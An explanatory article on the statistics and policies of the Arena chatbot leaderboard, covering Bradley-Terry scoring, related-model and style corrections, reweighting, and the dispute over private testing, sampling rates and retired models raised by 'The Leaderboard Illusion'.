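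More votes narrow a confidence interval but do not necessarily make a ranking more robust to targeted removal of votes. If one model wins 51,000 of 100,000 votes against another, it leads by 7 points, plus or minus 2, which is clear statistical evidence that users prefer it. Yet removing 2,001 of its wins, about 2% of the votes, would reverse the order. With a million votes split in the same proportion, the interval would be about a third as wide, but reversing the order would still require removing about 2% of the votes.

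Huang and colleagues also point out that the bootstrap assumes votes are independent, but the same person may vote on several prompts. By January 2024, LMSYS had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 per user. If each person's votes reflect consistent tastes, resampling votes individually makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling users, along with all their votes, would account for this. No form of resampling can correct for selective reporting, such as a company testing several models privately and publishing only the best score.

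## Does one score per model fit the votes, and are the votes a fair sample?

The Bradley–Terry fit produces scores even when no set of scores can match the votes. In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C by 60 votes to 40, but A and C split 100 votes evenly, and the fitted scores matched none of the three results.

A likelihood-ratio test measures this kind of misfit. Its statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the votes under a more flexible model and their log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry fit. In the example, a model with a separate win rate for each pair matches the results exactly, and the statistic is 5.4. If one score per model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.8 in only about 5% of samples, so even these 300 votes are moderate evidence against that assumption.

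### Votes between related models

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) applied a likelihood-ratio test to 1.8 million votes that Arena users cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected the Bradley–Terry model to fail for closely related models. The idea comes from a 1960 example by the economist Gérard Debreu about two recordings of the same piece of music. They differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest, whereas the choice between either recording and something quite different is a matter of taste. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against the same other models implied that it would win 60.3%.

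The team sorted pairs of models by relationship before using any votes, then added a multiplier k for each kind of relationship:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's strength − B's strength)

Unrelated models have k = 1, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that every k is 1. The main analysis excluded ties, then any pair of models with fewer than 50 remaining votes. Its likelihood-ratio statistic was 177.6, whereas the average would be about 3 if the Bradley–Terry model were correct. The votes varied more than independent votes should, but the statistic was still 104 after adjusting for this.

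| Relationship | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k with ties as half-wins | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. The effect is smaller under the Arena's own tie rule, which counts each tie as half a win, because related models tie more often than unrelated ones and ties pull a result towards even. GPT-4-0314's 27-point lead over GPT-4-0613 corresponded to an expected score of 54%, which would rise to about 55% with either multiplier for versions.

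The 2025 votes came from a separate release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the three multipliers differed significantly from 1, but there were too few votes to show that each one did. Similar wording in two models' answers predicted the effect so well in this release that knowing how the models were related added almost nothing, although it still mattered in the older votes. The data can't show whether people judge similar answers more decisively or whether users disagree about traits that related models share.

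Correcting for these relationships barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The corrected and original rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no model's score moved by more than 8 points. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and more direct votes would reduce the error. Using votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes there were.

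### Correcting for style and position

When the Arena's operators find that something other than the choice of models influences votes, they can add it to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for answer length, headers, bold text and lists.

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + Σ γ × (style difference)

The style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ coefficients together with the models' strengths. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the regression attributes part of a long-winded model's success to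 length.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes are much larger than those from the correction for related models.

LMSYS cautioned that the analysis was observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length can take away credit the model deserves. The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

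Arena added two more terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new source. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. The position term is in effect the constant that LMSYS's original regression left out, but it applies only to these battles.

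All these terms add to the log-odds, but the effect Bakshi and colleagues found multiplies the gap between two models, so the terms don't remove it.

Arena's factuality leaderboard changes what the score measures by combining votes with labels for whether the claims in an answer are true. The labels have a default weight of 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (July 2026), readers have to switch this option on.

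### Uneven pairings and reweighting

If one score per model fitted perfectly, the choice of pairings would affect only the precision of the scores. When the fit is approximate, the pairings also affect the scores themselves. Suppose A and C still split their votes evenly and the other two pairs still have 100 votes each, split 60 to 40. The fitted scores then depend on how often A and C meet:

| A–C votes | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
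|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 points | 117 points |
| 100 | 23 points | 47 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 7 points |

The users' preferences are the same in every row. Uneven pairing can also reverse the order of two models. If C won 55% of its battles with A, A would lead C by 23 points with 100 votes between them, but C would lead by about 27 points with 1,000 votes.

The Arena had a good reason to pair models unevenly, because closely matched models need more votes to separate. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS described a rule that chooses each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

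σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ measures how much its results vary. The rule favors pairs with few votes or unpredictable results.

To keep these choices from skewing the scores, LMSYS divided each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of sampling that pair. In the example with 1,000 A–C votes, each of those votes would count a tenth as much as a vote on another pair, and A's lead over B would return to 23 points. The scores then estimate what the fit would give if every pair met equally often. The predictions for individual pairs are still wrong, because reweighting only changes how the fit compromises between inconsistent results. Reweighting also makes the scores less precise, because a lucky win in a rarely sampled pair counts for more.

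Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena sets. This is a reasonable claim about pairings if every pair of models has some chance of being matched. It does not cover the choice of which scores to publish or changes in the prompts that users write.

### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the Arena's policies favored a few large companies. They combined several data sets covering 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides of the argument that followed had a stake in it.

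Their first charge was that companies could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best result. The team asked anonymous models who had made them and, by this approximate method, counted 27 private models from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

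The paper's estimates of the gain are inconsistent. A summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In its published reply, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary standard deviation, which determined the result. The 100-point estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between the variants' scores, while the 50-point estimate requires only about 27.

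Arena simulated identical models, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If about a third of battles end in ties, a score from 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. The bias shrinks as new votes arrive after release, and another 3,000 votes would roughly halve it.

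Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

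Arena's simulation deliberately leaves out such real differences. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. When versions really do differ, the published score can be accurate for the published model. But a company that tries many versions can still overtake a company that submits only one, even if the second company's models are better on average, so rank depends partly on the number of attempts.

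It therefore matters who knew that developers could test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues called the policy undisclosed and found no private tests by academic labs. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

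### Sampling rates and training data

The second charge was that some companies' models appeared more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of these models.

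Arena also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that the share of open models was 40.9% when models with freely available weights, such as Llama and Gemma, were included. The published paper counts the two groups separately, at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides largely agreed on the numbers.

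Reweighting can correct the scores for unequal sampling, but companies still keep the data they collect. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their battles. Recent prompts are useful for training because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

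To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, which uses an AI model to judge answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
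|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so cannot show a gain of that size on the Arena. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, and that it did not improve general knowledge in this case. It gives no reliable estimate of the effect on an Arena score.

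### Retired models

Singh and colleagues' third criticism was that the Arena had stopped showing most of its models without saying so. They found that 205 of the 243 models almost never appeared in new battles, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. These rarely shown models made up 80% of proprietary models and between 87% and 89% of open ones.

Retirement can distort the scores when users' prompts change. A model with fixed weights may still become stronger or weaker relative to others as people ask different questions. A retired model's votes all come from the older questions. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model A beat model B 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring B before the second task became common changed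 the final ranking of all four models. Reweighting can make a retired model's old votes count for more, but it can't show how the model would have done on newer prompts.

Retiring models can also weaken the chains of shared opponents that connect models. The Bradley–Terry fit has a unique, finite solution only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which models could meet put four of them in the wrong order. The paper does not show that the Arena's own network had become disconnected. In August 2025, Arena said that battles against models no longer on the leaderboard still count in the fit, which helps preserve the connections.

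In its reply, Arena did not dispute the number of retired models and promised to mark them clearly. Singh and colleagues do not seem to have responded in detail. Their slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference presented the paper's main findings again without addressing Arena's objections.

### What Arena changed

Arena initially promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. The "preliminary" label Arena introduced in September 2025 applies more widely, to any model that users tested anonymously before release. But Arena keeps the label only until there are "enough" new votes, and it doesn't say how many that is.

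Under the April 2026 policy, a company can't stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score after at least 1,000 votes. A company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena shares the model's results privately. Companies may still test several variants, with no fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% can be used for private tests.

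Other rules address the risk that a company publishes a score for one model and releases another. In April 2025, Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version customized for human preference. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they added the public version for comparison. Under the 2026 policy, a company that wants a model's score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and must release it within two weeks. Arena removes the entry if the models differ.

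Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. It did not adopt their proposals to publish every private score, limit each company to about three variants at a time, or retire equal shares of open and proprietary models. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* had restricted the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide, but companies could still test several variants privately and withdraw them.
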